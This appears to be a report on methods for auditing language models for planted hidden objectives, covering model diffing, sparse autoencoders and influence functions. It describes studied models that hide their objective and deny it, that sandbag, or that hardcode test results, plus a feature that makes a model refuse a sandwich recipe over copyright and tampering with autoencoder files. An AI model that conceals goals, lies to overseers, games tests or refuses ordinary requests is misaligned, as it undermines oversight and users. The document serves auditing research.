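In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched up stretches of text with the same content. They trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, with some features reserved for each model. One feature found only in Qwen was connected to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers strengthened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and when they suppressed it, Qwen answered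 more truthfully. A feature found only in Llama made that model insist on American superiority.

The researchers had expected to find political features because of earlier work. In a second comparison, they found a feature they had not expected. It made OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests because of copyright. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

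A civil-society group might look for preferences like these, and the models are in real use. But most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The dictionary had 131,072 features, and 5 percent of that is about 6,500 candidates. The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower ones, such as a feature about the status of Taiwan, in only two or three. An auditor who trained one crosscoder and found nothing could therefore have missed a feature by chance.

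Two unrelated models also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with hidden objectives. A preference that only one of them has could come from the web pages its developer collected for training. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether anyone trained these features in deliberately. When an auditor compares a model with the base it was fine-tuned from, they at least know that any difference arose during fine-tuning.

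Some substitutes for a trusted base take fewer resources, but there is little evidence for them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that logit amplification still works on AuditBench when a safety-prompted reference replaces the base. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a limited number of the suspect model's parameters to make a hidden behavior more noticeable. This method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, but it still requires a control model or a control behavior. Auditors can also have a language model compare the answers of any two models, which *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found about as effective as using an autoencoder.

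### Which comparison to try first

| Method | Models in memory at once | Computing for two 70B models on H100s | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | One | About 21 seconds | A list of tokens |
| Activation Difference Lens | One | About 35 seconds, plus steering | Tokens and exaggerated answers |
| Logit-difference amplification | Two | Depends on the number of answers | Exaggerated answers |
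| Delta-Crosscoder | Two | About 40 card-hours | Features to interpret |

An outsider with a base model should start with Diff Mining. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in any audit, and that advice applies even more strongly to someone with little money or experience. It needs no training and no steering strength to tune, it works better when the training data is diluted, and anyone can read the output. The Activation Difference Lens is a sensible next step because it runs in the same free program, the diffing-toolkit, and its steered answers can explain a puzzling token. Amplification is useful once the auditor has a topic to ask about. A crosscoder makes sense mainly for a small firm with an engineer to spare, or for a group that has no base model and can find a researcher to help.

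The phone buyer could do the first two in an evening on her own machine. She would run her assistant, its base and, if she can find one, an unrelated fine-tuned version of that base on general web pages and then on phone reviews. If one maker's name rises only in her assistant's list, she can include that maker in her next Petri seeds and test whether the recommendations change when she swaps the brand names.

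## Borrowing or training a sparse autoencoder

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder without a base model for comparison, but the autoencoder must be trained on the suspect model or a close relative, because one model's features don't apply to an unrelated one. She can download an autoencoder for some popular open models but has to train her own for others.

### What training rewards

Reading an activation one number at a time is impractical because each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B might turn the activation's 8,192 numbers into 65,536 features, with about 120 active on a typical token.

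The first half, the encoder, is the step that the earlier script ran on the sentence about phones. In general form, with x for the activation and σ for the rule that sets most features to zero, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the features that are left:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant.

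Developers use different rules for σ. Google uses thresholds, as in the script, while Alibaba keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token.

With thresholds, the basic form of training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. In the second term, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each. A higher λ gives shorter lists of active features, which are easier to read, but a worse reconstruction. Google mostly uses a variant that penalizes departures from a target number of active features, which involves the same trade-off.

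The formula helps explain how an autoencoder can miss something an auditor cares about. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the other active features. Using it at strength s lowers the first term by s² and raises the second by λ, so training favors using it only if

s² > λ

A planted preference that shifts the activations only slightly may fail this test. The autoencoder can also lack a feature for a stronger preference if the training text rarely brings it out, because the feature would barely reduce the total training loss. Google acknowledges that autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones, with more features, pick up.

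Training can also break up a broad concept. *An introduction to SAEs and their variants for mech interp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with elephants. "Elephant" and "words starting with E" are both natural concepts, but the word "elephant" would activate both features, and training penalizes every active feature. The autoencoder can activate one fewer by learning "elephant" and "words starting with E except elephant". In the same way, a feature for a phone maker could come to exclude the company's best-known phone, and an auditor who watched only that feature would see no activation when the model discussed that phone.

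### How features get their labels

To label a feature, developers usually collect passages where it is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. Google also tests the label by giving it to a language model with a shuffled list of passages and asking the model to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Rarely active features scored slightly better than common ones.

Many published labels have no such score. For example, one Neuronpedia page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows the label "car models", generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and marks it as unscored. Visitors can click a button next to the label to use a different language model to generate a new label.

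An auditor with a particular suspicion can start without feature labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a method that ranks features by the difference in their average activation between a set of texts with a property and a set without it. The auditor then has to interpret only the top few features.

### What an auditor can download

Google published the largest free collection of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models in all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. To make it, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, took about 15 percent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B.

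Alibaba followed in May 2026 with Qwen-Scope, which covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. An auditor can load the autoencoder for any of the 64 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model in SAELens, as Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* shows. That is the only chat model of the seven; the others are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap with autoencoders for the chat versions of three small Qwen3 models.

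Meta has left others to train sparse autoencoders for its Llama models. *Llama Scope* (2024) introduced 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers only layer 50.

Individuals have released sparse autoencoders for some newer models. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* lists a set by Andy Arditi with 131,000 features per layer, and the company Goodfire has shared one for layer 15 of the same model. For Google's Gemma 4 family, *gemma loupe* covers all 35 layers of the small E2B model, and Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* covers one layer of the 31-billion-parameter model.

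Most very large models have no publicly available autoencoder. The main exception is DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, for which Goodfire trained two, one on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* says that most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so the company also uploaded the passages that activate each feature most strongly. These help outsiders understand the features, but they still have to run the model to see which ones are active.

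| Model | Available autoencoders | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer, base and chat | Google, the model's developer |
| Gemma 4 E2B | All 35 layers | A Hugging Face user |
| Gemma 4 31B | Layer 30 | David Chanin |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, mostly base versions | Alibaba, the models' developer |
| Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | A set trained on public text | Independent researchers |
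| Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | Fudan University |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | Goodfire |
| gpt-oss-20b | At least layers 11 and 15 | Andy Arditi, Goodfire |
| DeepSeek R1 | Two, for reasoning and mathematics | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, GLM, Kimi, Mistral | None on Neuronpedia's list | |

The last row is based on Neuronpedia's list of releases in mid-October 2026. Someone may have published an autoencoder for one of these models elsewhere, but a newcomer would have trouble finding it. Goodfire reports collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking overnight, yet the list has no autoencoder for any Kimi model.

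If the phone buyer's assistant is one of Mistral's small models, she will probably have to train her own sparse autoencoder. A small firm that wants to check a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5 27B is much more likely to find one it can borrow.

### Borrowing across a fine-tune

The suspect model is often a fine-tuned version of the model the autoencoder was trained on, and in many cases the features carry over. When Google made autoencoders for its chat models, it started with its base-model autoencoders and continued training them on conversations. Google cites earlier findings by its own researchers that adapting autoencoders this way usually requires replacing few features and preserves reconstruction quality.

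Those results are about features in general, not the particular one an auditor is looking for. A planted preference may change so little of the average activation that the reconstruction stays good without a feature for it. Unlike the autoencoder in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, a public one was trained before the suspect model was fine-tuned, so it can only represent a new behavior through its existing features. A feature for the phone maker may be enough to detect the preference.

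Borrowing an autoencoder is riskier when the model has been retrained more heavily. The Fudan team that made Llama Scope trained a separate set of autoencoders for a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and Neuronpedia hosts the set as *Llama Scope R1*. Goodfire found that the active features in DeepSeek R1 differed strongly between the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its final answer. An autoencoder trained on ordinary web text could therefore do badly on the reasoning, where a hidden preference might be easiest to notice.

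### Training one layer

To train an autoencoder, the auditor runs text through the model and records one layer's output for each token. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, this takes

2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

or about 97 hours on one H100 at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier. The autoencoder itself is much smaller. With 65,536 features, its two matrices contain 2 × 65,536 × 8,192 ≈ 1.07 billion numbers, and fitting them takes

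6 × 1.07 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 4.5 hours. At Nebius's price of $4.50 an hour, the whole job costs about $460.

Saving the activations before training would take 16 TB of disk space at two bytes per number. Training programs usually avoid this by running a batch of text through the model, keeping the activations in a temporary buffer, shuffling them, training the autoencoder on them and then replacing them with new ones. Shuffling matters because neighboring tokens come from the same passage and have similar activations.

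She can save more by running the model only through layer 50. That layer's output doesn't depend on later layers, so she doesn't need to load or run them. This cuts the bill to about $300 and the weights from 140 GB to about 90 GB, which leaves enough room on two H100s for the roughly 17 GB the autoencoder needs during training.

A hobbyist's published result suggests that these estimates are realistic. According to Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B*, training an autoencoder for one layer on about 50 million tokens took around four hours on an RTX 4090. The formula gives about three hours for running the whole model on a card a fifth as fast as an H100.

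The phone buyer could do something similar with a 14-billion-parameter assistant. If she reads the middle layer and limits the autoencoder to 32,768 features, the first half of the model and the autoencoder together take up about 20 GB, which fits on a 4090. Training on 200 million tokens would take about 11 hours.

Costs rise quickly when the auditor wants more than one layer:

| Autoencoders trained on a billion tokens | H100 hours | Rent |
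|---|---|---|
| One layer of a 14B model | 22 | $100 |
| One layer of a 70B model | 102 | $460 |
| All 80 layers of a 70B model, one each | 455 | $2,050 |
| All 80 layers, with the range of options Google offers | 9,200 | $41,500 |

The third row's cost, which looks affordable for a small firm, applies only if one pass through the text feeds all 80 autoencoders at once. Together they would need about 1.4 TB of GPU memory, or some 20 H100s running in sync, and few outsiders could write the software for that. Training them one after another would mean running the text through the model 80 times, which would cost more than $30,000.

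The last row assumes twelve autoencoders per layer, as in Google's 2024 collection, which covers three places in each layer with two widths and two levels of sparsity at each. Google trained on far more text, 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder. At 4 billion tokens, the last row would cost about $166,000. All three kinds of outsider can afford one layer, but not a full suite for a large model.

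For trillion-parameter models, the main difficulty is the software. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, processing a billion tokens takes about 20 hours and costs $860 at Nebius's price for eight H200s. An auditor without comparable software would pay for many more hours.

### How much text is enough

Auditors can save money by training an autoencoder on less text, but how well this works depends on what they want from it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on three language models with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token versions, and the features often did about as well on tests of whether a single feature can pick out a known concept.

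The features were much less stable. The researchers paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token version and compared their directions. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the directions closely agreed for only 2 percent of features at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Other work they cite suggests that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction. This is somewhat reassuring, but features representing a rare preference would also contribute little.

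An auditor who trains on 50 million tokens should therefore expect a rather different list from a second run. More text also provides more examples of rare subjects. If the phone maker's name appears once in a million tokens, 50 million tokens contain about 50 examples and a billion contain about 1,000.

She can improve the odds by choosing the text, which is the main advantage of training her own autoencoder. She can mix phone reviews and shopping conversations into general web pages, and she can record the activations from the suspect model itself, so that anything fine-tuning added is at least present in the data. If she has no idea what the model might be hiding, she can't target the text and has to use a wide range of it instead.

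### Trusting the developer's tools

Google and Alibaba made the most complete collections of sparse autoencoders, each for its own models. An auditor who uses Qwen-Scope to look for a preference Alibaba might have planted relies on Alibaba's choice of training text, layers and model versions, and on its feature labels if she uses them. *Qwen-Scope* drew its text from the company's in-house pretraining data, so she can't check which subjects the text left out. If the text rarely mentioned a subject, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, whether or not anyone intended that.

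There is no evidence that any company has shaped an autoencoder to hide something, and a company with a secret could more easily publish none. The problem also disappears when the suspect is not the autoencoder's publisher. For example, a small firm checking an unknown company's fine-tuned version of Qwen can treat Alibaba's autoencoders as neutral, as long as it downloads them from Alibaba. The source matters because *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) found that someone can tamper with an autoencoder file while several of the usual quality scores change little.

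The cheapest check is to measure the reconstruction error on text the auditor picks herself. Google uses the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average. She can compute this error for both the original model and the suspect, on general web pages and on phone reviews. A much higher error on the reviews would mean that the autoencoder covers that subject badly. Google measured the error on about 2 million tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly 12 minutes to process that many on one H100.

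A low reconstruction error is limited evidence of an autoencoder's quality. Google notes that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of that quality, and the autoencoders of Ghosh and colleagues produced good reconstructions even when almost none of their features matched. A company could also leave out one narrow subject and barely change the average error.

Training a second autoencoder on public text is a stronger check, and for one layer it costs a few hundred dollars at most. If both autoencoders have a feature that responds to the phone maker and to praise, the auditor can be fairly confident that the developer's choices didn't create it. If only the one she trained has it, she has learned less, because autoencoders trained in good faith also learn different features. She could train a third from a different random start to see whether the feature appears again.

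Labels are the easiest part to replace. To relabel all 65,536 features with 3,000 tokens of examples each, a language model would have to read about 200 million tokens, which would cost about $200 at Claude Haiku 4.5's launch price. Relabeling only the 200 features that matter most to an audit would cost about a dollar. The auditor should take the examples from her own text, have a language model from a different company write the labels, and test each label on passages that model hasn't seen.

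## Reading a suspect model with a borrowed sparse autoencoder

An auditor who has an autoencoder for the suspect model can turn any answer into a list of features and look for ones that don't belong. Some of the most useful public evidence on how well this works comes from Llama 3.3 70B and the autoencoder Goodfire trained for it, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. The autoencoder is a single 4.3 GB file, so it adds little to the hardware an auditor needs for the model.

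### From prompts to a hypothesis

Suppose a small firm wants to ship a shopping assistant that another company fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, and the firm's engineer suspects that the assistant favors one phone maker. Goodfire's autoencoder covers only layer 50, so the layer is already fixed, but she has to choose the prompts.

The engineer should ask which phone to buy, rather than ask about hidden preferences, and record the activations while the assistant answers. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. One, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing text as seemingly random characters, but would not reveal what the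 instructions were.

Next she ranks the features. Cywiński and colleagues push features that are active on almost any text down the list with a score borrowed from search engines:

score(f) = (average activation of f) × log(1 / d_f)

The average covers the tokens the auditor has selected, and d_f is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, the second factor is about 0.7 for a feature active on half of all tokens and 6.9 for one active on a token in a thousand. The rarer feature therefore scores about the same as the more common one when its average is a tenth as large.

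She should run the same answers through the original Llama and rank its features too. In the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, a smaller language model tried to guess each secret from information such as the top features. Features from the fine-tuned models generally helped it, but those from the originals did not, except that the original Llama could already read some Base64. If a feature ranks high in both models, it probably reflects the subject of phones rather than the fine-tuning.

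*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies a similar score to Chinese models that withhold information on politically sensitive topics, which is concealment that no researcher planted for a test. The researchers kept those topics out of the text they used to label features, so that the labels couldn't give away the answers. An auditor wants the labels to reveal what the model is hiding, and so should include plenty of text about phones.

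The engineer then reads passages that activate the top features. Neuronpedia's pages are a good start, but their passages and labels come from the original Llama, so she should also print the suspect model's own answers and highlight the tokens on which each feature is active. A few features she needs may be missing, because Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features before release. Goodfire offers safety researchers access to them on request, which an auditor should make if she is looking for a loyalty that involves encouraging violence.

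AuditBench automates more of these steps for its investigator agent. A program runs 50 generic prompts through the target model and records the top 50 features at each token. With 40 tokens per prompt, that would produce 100,000 entries, too many to read, so a language model discards positions whose features have no common theme. One target's responses were skeptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. Its features included AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent identified this behavior in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

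Finding a relevant feature doesn't always reveal the hidden behavior. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Across all the AuditBench models, the autoencoder helped the agent little. The agent ran on a small model, and a human engineer might make better guesses from the same features, though nobody has tested this on AuditBench.

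She can test a guess by steering the model as in the Activation Difference Lens, but with the feature's decoder direction instead of the difference between two models. If the feature drives the preference, adding its direction to the activations should make the assistant push the phone maker harder, and subtracting the feature's contribution should make it more neutral. OpenAI uses a version of this when it has models from before and after a problematic fine-tuning. It selects the features that differ most between the two, samples many answers while steering with each feature, and has a language model grade the answers.

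The engineer also has to steer with unrelated features. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to hide its abilities on a test and then steered it with features related to deception, evaluation and sandbagging. Steering recovered up to about 25 percent of the model's true ability, but the relevant features did only slightly better than unrelated ones. Someone who had tried only the deception features could easily have concluded that those features controlled the sandbagging.

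Finally, she questions the model again, but she shouldn't ask it to confirm her guess. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports asking the original Llama and a version with a known hidden objective 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and training. Both models' answers about themselves were unreliable. Swapping the brand names in a product comparison is a better test because it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself.

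### Rebuilding the auditing-game model

The version with the known objective is the public copy of Anthropic's 2025 auditing-game model, which exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so. Sheshadri and colleagues released it in December 2025 along with its training data. They built it in three stages, each with its own rank-256 adapter:

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on Anthropic's synthetic documents about the 52 biases, as plain text without any chat markers.
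2. They trained it to exploit the biases with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. For each prompt, the model wrote six answers, four of them under instructions to maximize the reward model's score. A language model counted the biases each answer exploited, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.
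3. They used DPO again to teach concealment. Claude invented ways to extract a confession, and the model answered with and without a system prompt that ordered it to lie about its quirks. The answers that concealed the objective became the preferred ones.

DPO replaced the reinforcement learning used in Anthropic's version and needs simpler software. It also worked better than fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers. After the second stage, the model exploited biases more often than before, including the five that the researchers had left out of that stage's data.

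The third stage worked very well. In one conversation, the model explained photosynthesis, gave an efficiency rate as both a percentage and odds, and recommended documentaries for no good reason. When the questioner asked about these habits, the model from before this stage blamed biases in reward models and cited an invented Oxford study. The final model said it found odds helpful and called the documentaries valuable suggestions. Across 100 automated interrogations, its confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator knew the biases or could write the start of the model's answers.

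Two methods that had worked on Anthropic's model also failed. The researchers had the model write the user's next message 100 times and complete a third-person passage about "the assistant" 100 times. Both revealed the objective before the third stage but almost never after it.

The public model seems more resistant than Anthropic's to the third-person method, which had succeeded 11.4 percent of the time. At that rate, 100 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely. The public model may be no harder to expose through user messages, though, because Anthropic's success rate with them was only 1.2 percent, and at that rate 100 samples would contain no success about 30 percent of the time.

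### Feature 30277

After exhausting the questioning methods, Sheshadri and colleagues tried Goodfire's autoencoder. They looked at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, when the model has processed the prompt and is about to answer. They summed each feature's activation at that token over all the prompts in the second-stage data, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

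One of them, feature 30277, was active at the points in its answers where the model applied a bias, such as giving a country's population in parentheses, adding an unnecessary decimal place, recommending a movie, or encouraging the user to vote. These habits have no subject in common, so a feature that is active on all of them suggests that the model has learned a shared mechanism. The feature was also active in passages of the synthetic documents that described the biases or mentioned the Oxford study.

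This is encouraging for outsiders because, unlike the autoencoder in Anthropic's game, this one wasn't prepared for the task. Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama and a public collection of chatbot conversations. The method also takes little compute. Running 5,000 prompts of 100 tokens through the model takes about three minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

Recognizing the feature would be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in the original Llama it responds to several unrelated topics, mainly chemistry terms and technology but also machine learning. An auditor who read only the passages that activate it in the original model could easily dismiss it as a science feature. The researchers knew all the biases, so they could see at once that the highlighted tokens matched them. They ran no auditing game with this model and say they don't know whether finding the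 feature would have helped a team uncover the objective. They also report no steering test, so the feature may accompany the biases without causing them.

It isn't clear how unified the objective is in this copy. To test this, the researchers gave the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and checked whether the model followed that preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than to, say, an academic reviewer. Over training, the gap grew by 11 percentage points in Anthropic's version but only slightly in the Llama copy. The Llama model may have learned many odd habits but only a weak general tendency to please reward models, which would leave less of an objective for an auditor to find.

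Another method also revealed only the model's habits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned, and tested it on this model with 100 general questions. The model's answers described 16 of the 52 behaviors but never mentioned that it was optimizing for reward-model scores.

An outsider could combine these approaches. Diff Mining finds words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" in this model. She could write prompts around them, collect the strange answers and look for a feature that is active on every strange detail. Finding one would give her a reason to think the habits share a cause, which a list of words doesn't provide. The plan is plausible, but someone who doesn't know the biases still needs to try it.

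### Forty-three features for about five dollars

The public release also let people outside the labs study the model. An independent student researcher, working alone with two AI assistants to help with the code and statistics, looked for features that separate concealment from confession. The third-stage training data has 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The student loaded the model at 8 bits on one rented H200 and had it read each answer without the prompt. A script averaged the layer-50 activations over the answer's tokens and ran the average through Goodfire's autoencoder.

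The 7,146 answers took 30 to 40 minutes, which costs at most $3.60 at Nebius's price of $5.40 an hour. Downloading the 140 GB of original weights at one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes and add $1.70.

The student tested all 65,536 features and lowered the significance threshold to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ to correct for the number of tests. The student reported that 43 features passed, all of them more active in the concealing answers. Feature 53054 tends to be active on openings such as "That's an excellent question", and feature 6725 on stock self-descriptions such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to".

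The statistics have several mistakes. The list of significant features includes feature 4028, whose p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶ is about six times the threshold. The text describes paired tests, which look at the difference within each pair of answers, but the printed code runs a test for two unrelated groups. The student acknowledged in a follow-up post that a paired test would be more appropriate. The unpaired test may have hidden some real differences, because two answers to the same prompt tend to be alike and a paired test accounts for that. The code also counts features that differ in either direction, so some of the 43 could be more active in the confessions.

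More fundamentally, the method needs labeled pairs. An auditor who already had 3,573 confessions would know the objective and not need the autoencoder. The student had them only because Sheshadri and colleagues published their training data, and the concealing answers in that data came from a model instructed to lie. The final model was also trained on these pairs, so nobody knows whether the features would identify concealment in new answers.

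The features might also reflect the wording of the answers, since a feature for praise could activate in any model given the text "That's an excellent question". The student checked this by running the original Llama on the same answers, and later ran the versions from each training stage. The values below are the average activation on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones.

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After bias training | After concealment training |
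|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The original Llama has no hidden objective, yet feature 57634 separates the two kinds of answer more strongly in it than in the final model. The student concluded that the two features linked to deflection, 53054 and 6725, emerged only with concealment training. That fits feature 6725 fairly well, but feature 53054 already had half its final value in the original Llama. Feature 33404 is the most promising of the four because it shows no difference between the answers in the original, but its difference was largest after the first stage of training, before concealment training began.

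In the follow-up post, the student also tested whether the model tries to please reward models in particular. The model wrote 2,250 answers after reading that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature of style or content. It appeared to comply about 80 percent of the time in each case. The test took about 11 hours, or $59 at the same price. The result is hard to interpret, partly because the script counted any answer containing the digits "18" as mentioning a historical figure, so a bread recipe with an oven at 180 degrees would pass. The student warned that these checks were crude. The test also lacked a group of answers written without a stated preference, so much of the 80 percent could be how the model writes anyway. Adding such a group of 750 answers would have taken less than four hours and cost about $20.

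## Tracing behavior to training data the auditor cannot see

A model comparison or an autoencoder can show that an assistant treats one phone maker differently, but neither shows how it learned to. The training examples responsible might, and an auditor can use training-data attribution to look for them. A thousand invented customer chats that all end in the same recommendation would be hard to explain as an accident, while a few scattered web reviews of the ordinary kind would suggest that nobody planned the bias.

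### The counterfactual question

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model's behavior would change if someone added a particular passage to its training set. Training the model twice, with and without the passage, would answer this directly, but doing so takes far too much compute for a large model with millions of passages. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the answer from a single trained model.

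Let θ be the model's weights and f(θ) the log-probability that it recommends the phone maker when a customer asks for advice. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on passage z, which is high when the model predicts the passage badly and which training tries to reduce. If training gave z a little extra weight, the model would end up with slightly different weights. The influence of z is the rate at which f changes as that extra weight grows from zero:

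I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the loss on z changes with each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The gradient ∇f(θ) describes which weight changes make the recommendation more likely. The influence is positive if training on z moves the weights in a direction that makes the recommendation more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data and enlarges those that would barely affect it. With N passages in the training set, the predicted effect of adding one more copy of z is I(z)/N.

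The formula describes a tiny change around the finished model, which *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls a local reweighting analysis, so it may poorly predict what would have happened if a developer had left out 10,000 examples. It also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss larger reorganizations of what a model has learned.

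### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter model has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store. A method called EK-FAC first treats each weight matrix separately. For each one it then replaces the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices:

H ≈ A ⊗ S

A records how the matrix's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of A multiplies every entry of S. One of the larger weight matrices in Llama 3.3 70B measures 8,192 by 28,672. Its part of the Hessian would have 5.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, while A and S together have about 890 million. The product is also easy to invert, because its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. Finally, EK-FAC remeasures the curvature along the directions that A and S define, which corrects some of the error. Grosse and colleagues used this method to compute influences for models of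 up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million.

The gradients are the other problem, because each passage has one as large as the model itself. A method called TRAK multiplies every gradient g by a random matrix P with far fewer rows than g has entries, and keeps only the short vector Pg. Random projections roughly preserve dot products:

(Pg) · (Pg′) ≈ g · g′

An auditor can therefore store the short vectors once and compare them with each new question. LoGRA, a later method, projects each weight matrix's gradient from both sides, which needs much smaller random matrices. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the result further by storing it as the product of two thin matrices, much as a LoRA adapter does. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this cut the stored gradients from 1,639 to 81 GiB with little loss of quality.

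### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers test an attribution method by training many copies of a small model on random subsets of the data and checking whether the method's scores predict how the copies differ. For *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 400 copies of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual differences, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

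| Method | What it requires besides the data | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Control of the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar, which compresses gradients | The final model | 0.18 |

The makers of Llama and Qwen published only final weights, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE, which need the history of the training run, only on their own fine-tuning runs. The methods they can apply to a downloaded model have the weakest correlations. Li and colleagues measured 0.39 for EK-FAC, though the values vary by experiment. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 for a newer method that follows the training run step by step, in a test that removed single examples from GPT-2's training. This method also needs the run's history.

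The top of the list is sometimes unreliable too, which matters more than a weak overall correlation because an auditor reads only the top. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC did poorly at picking relevant passages for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and that repeating the computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The failure may be partly because the model was fairly small and there were only 400 passages to choose from.

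Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the evidence at that size is indirect. Li and colleagues applied their method to Apertus-70B, an open model with public fine-tuning data. They had a language model rate how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each of 1,000 answers. The average rating was 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for LoGRA. Many of the top examples an auditor finds will probably be only loosely related to the answer she asked about.

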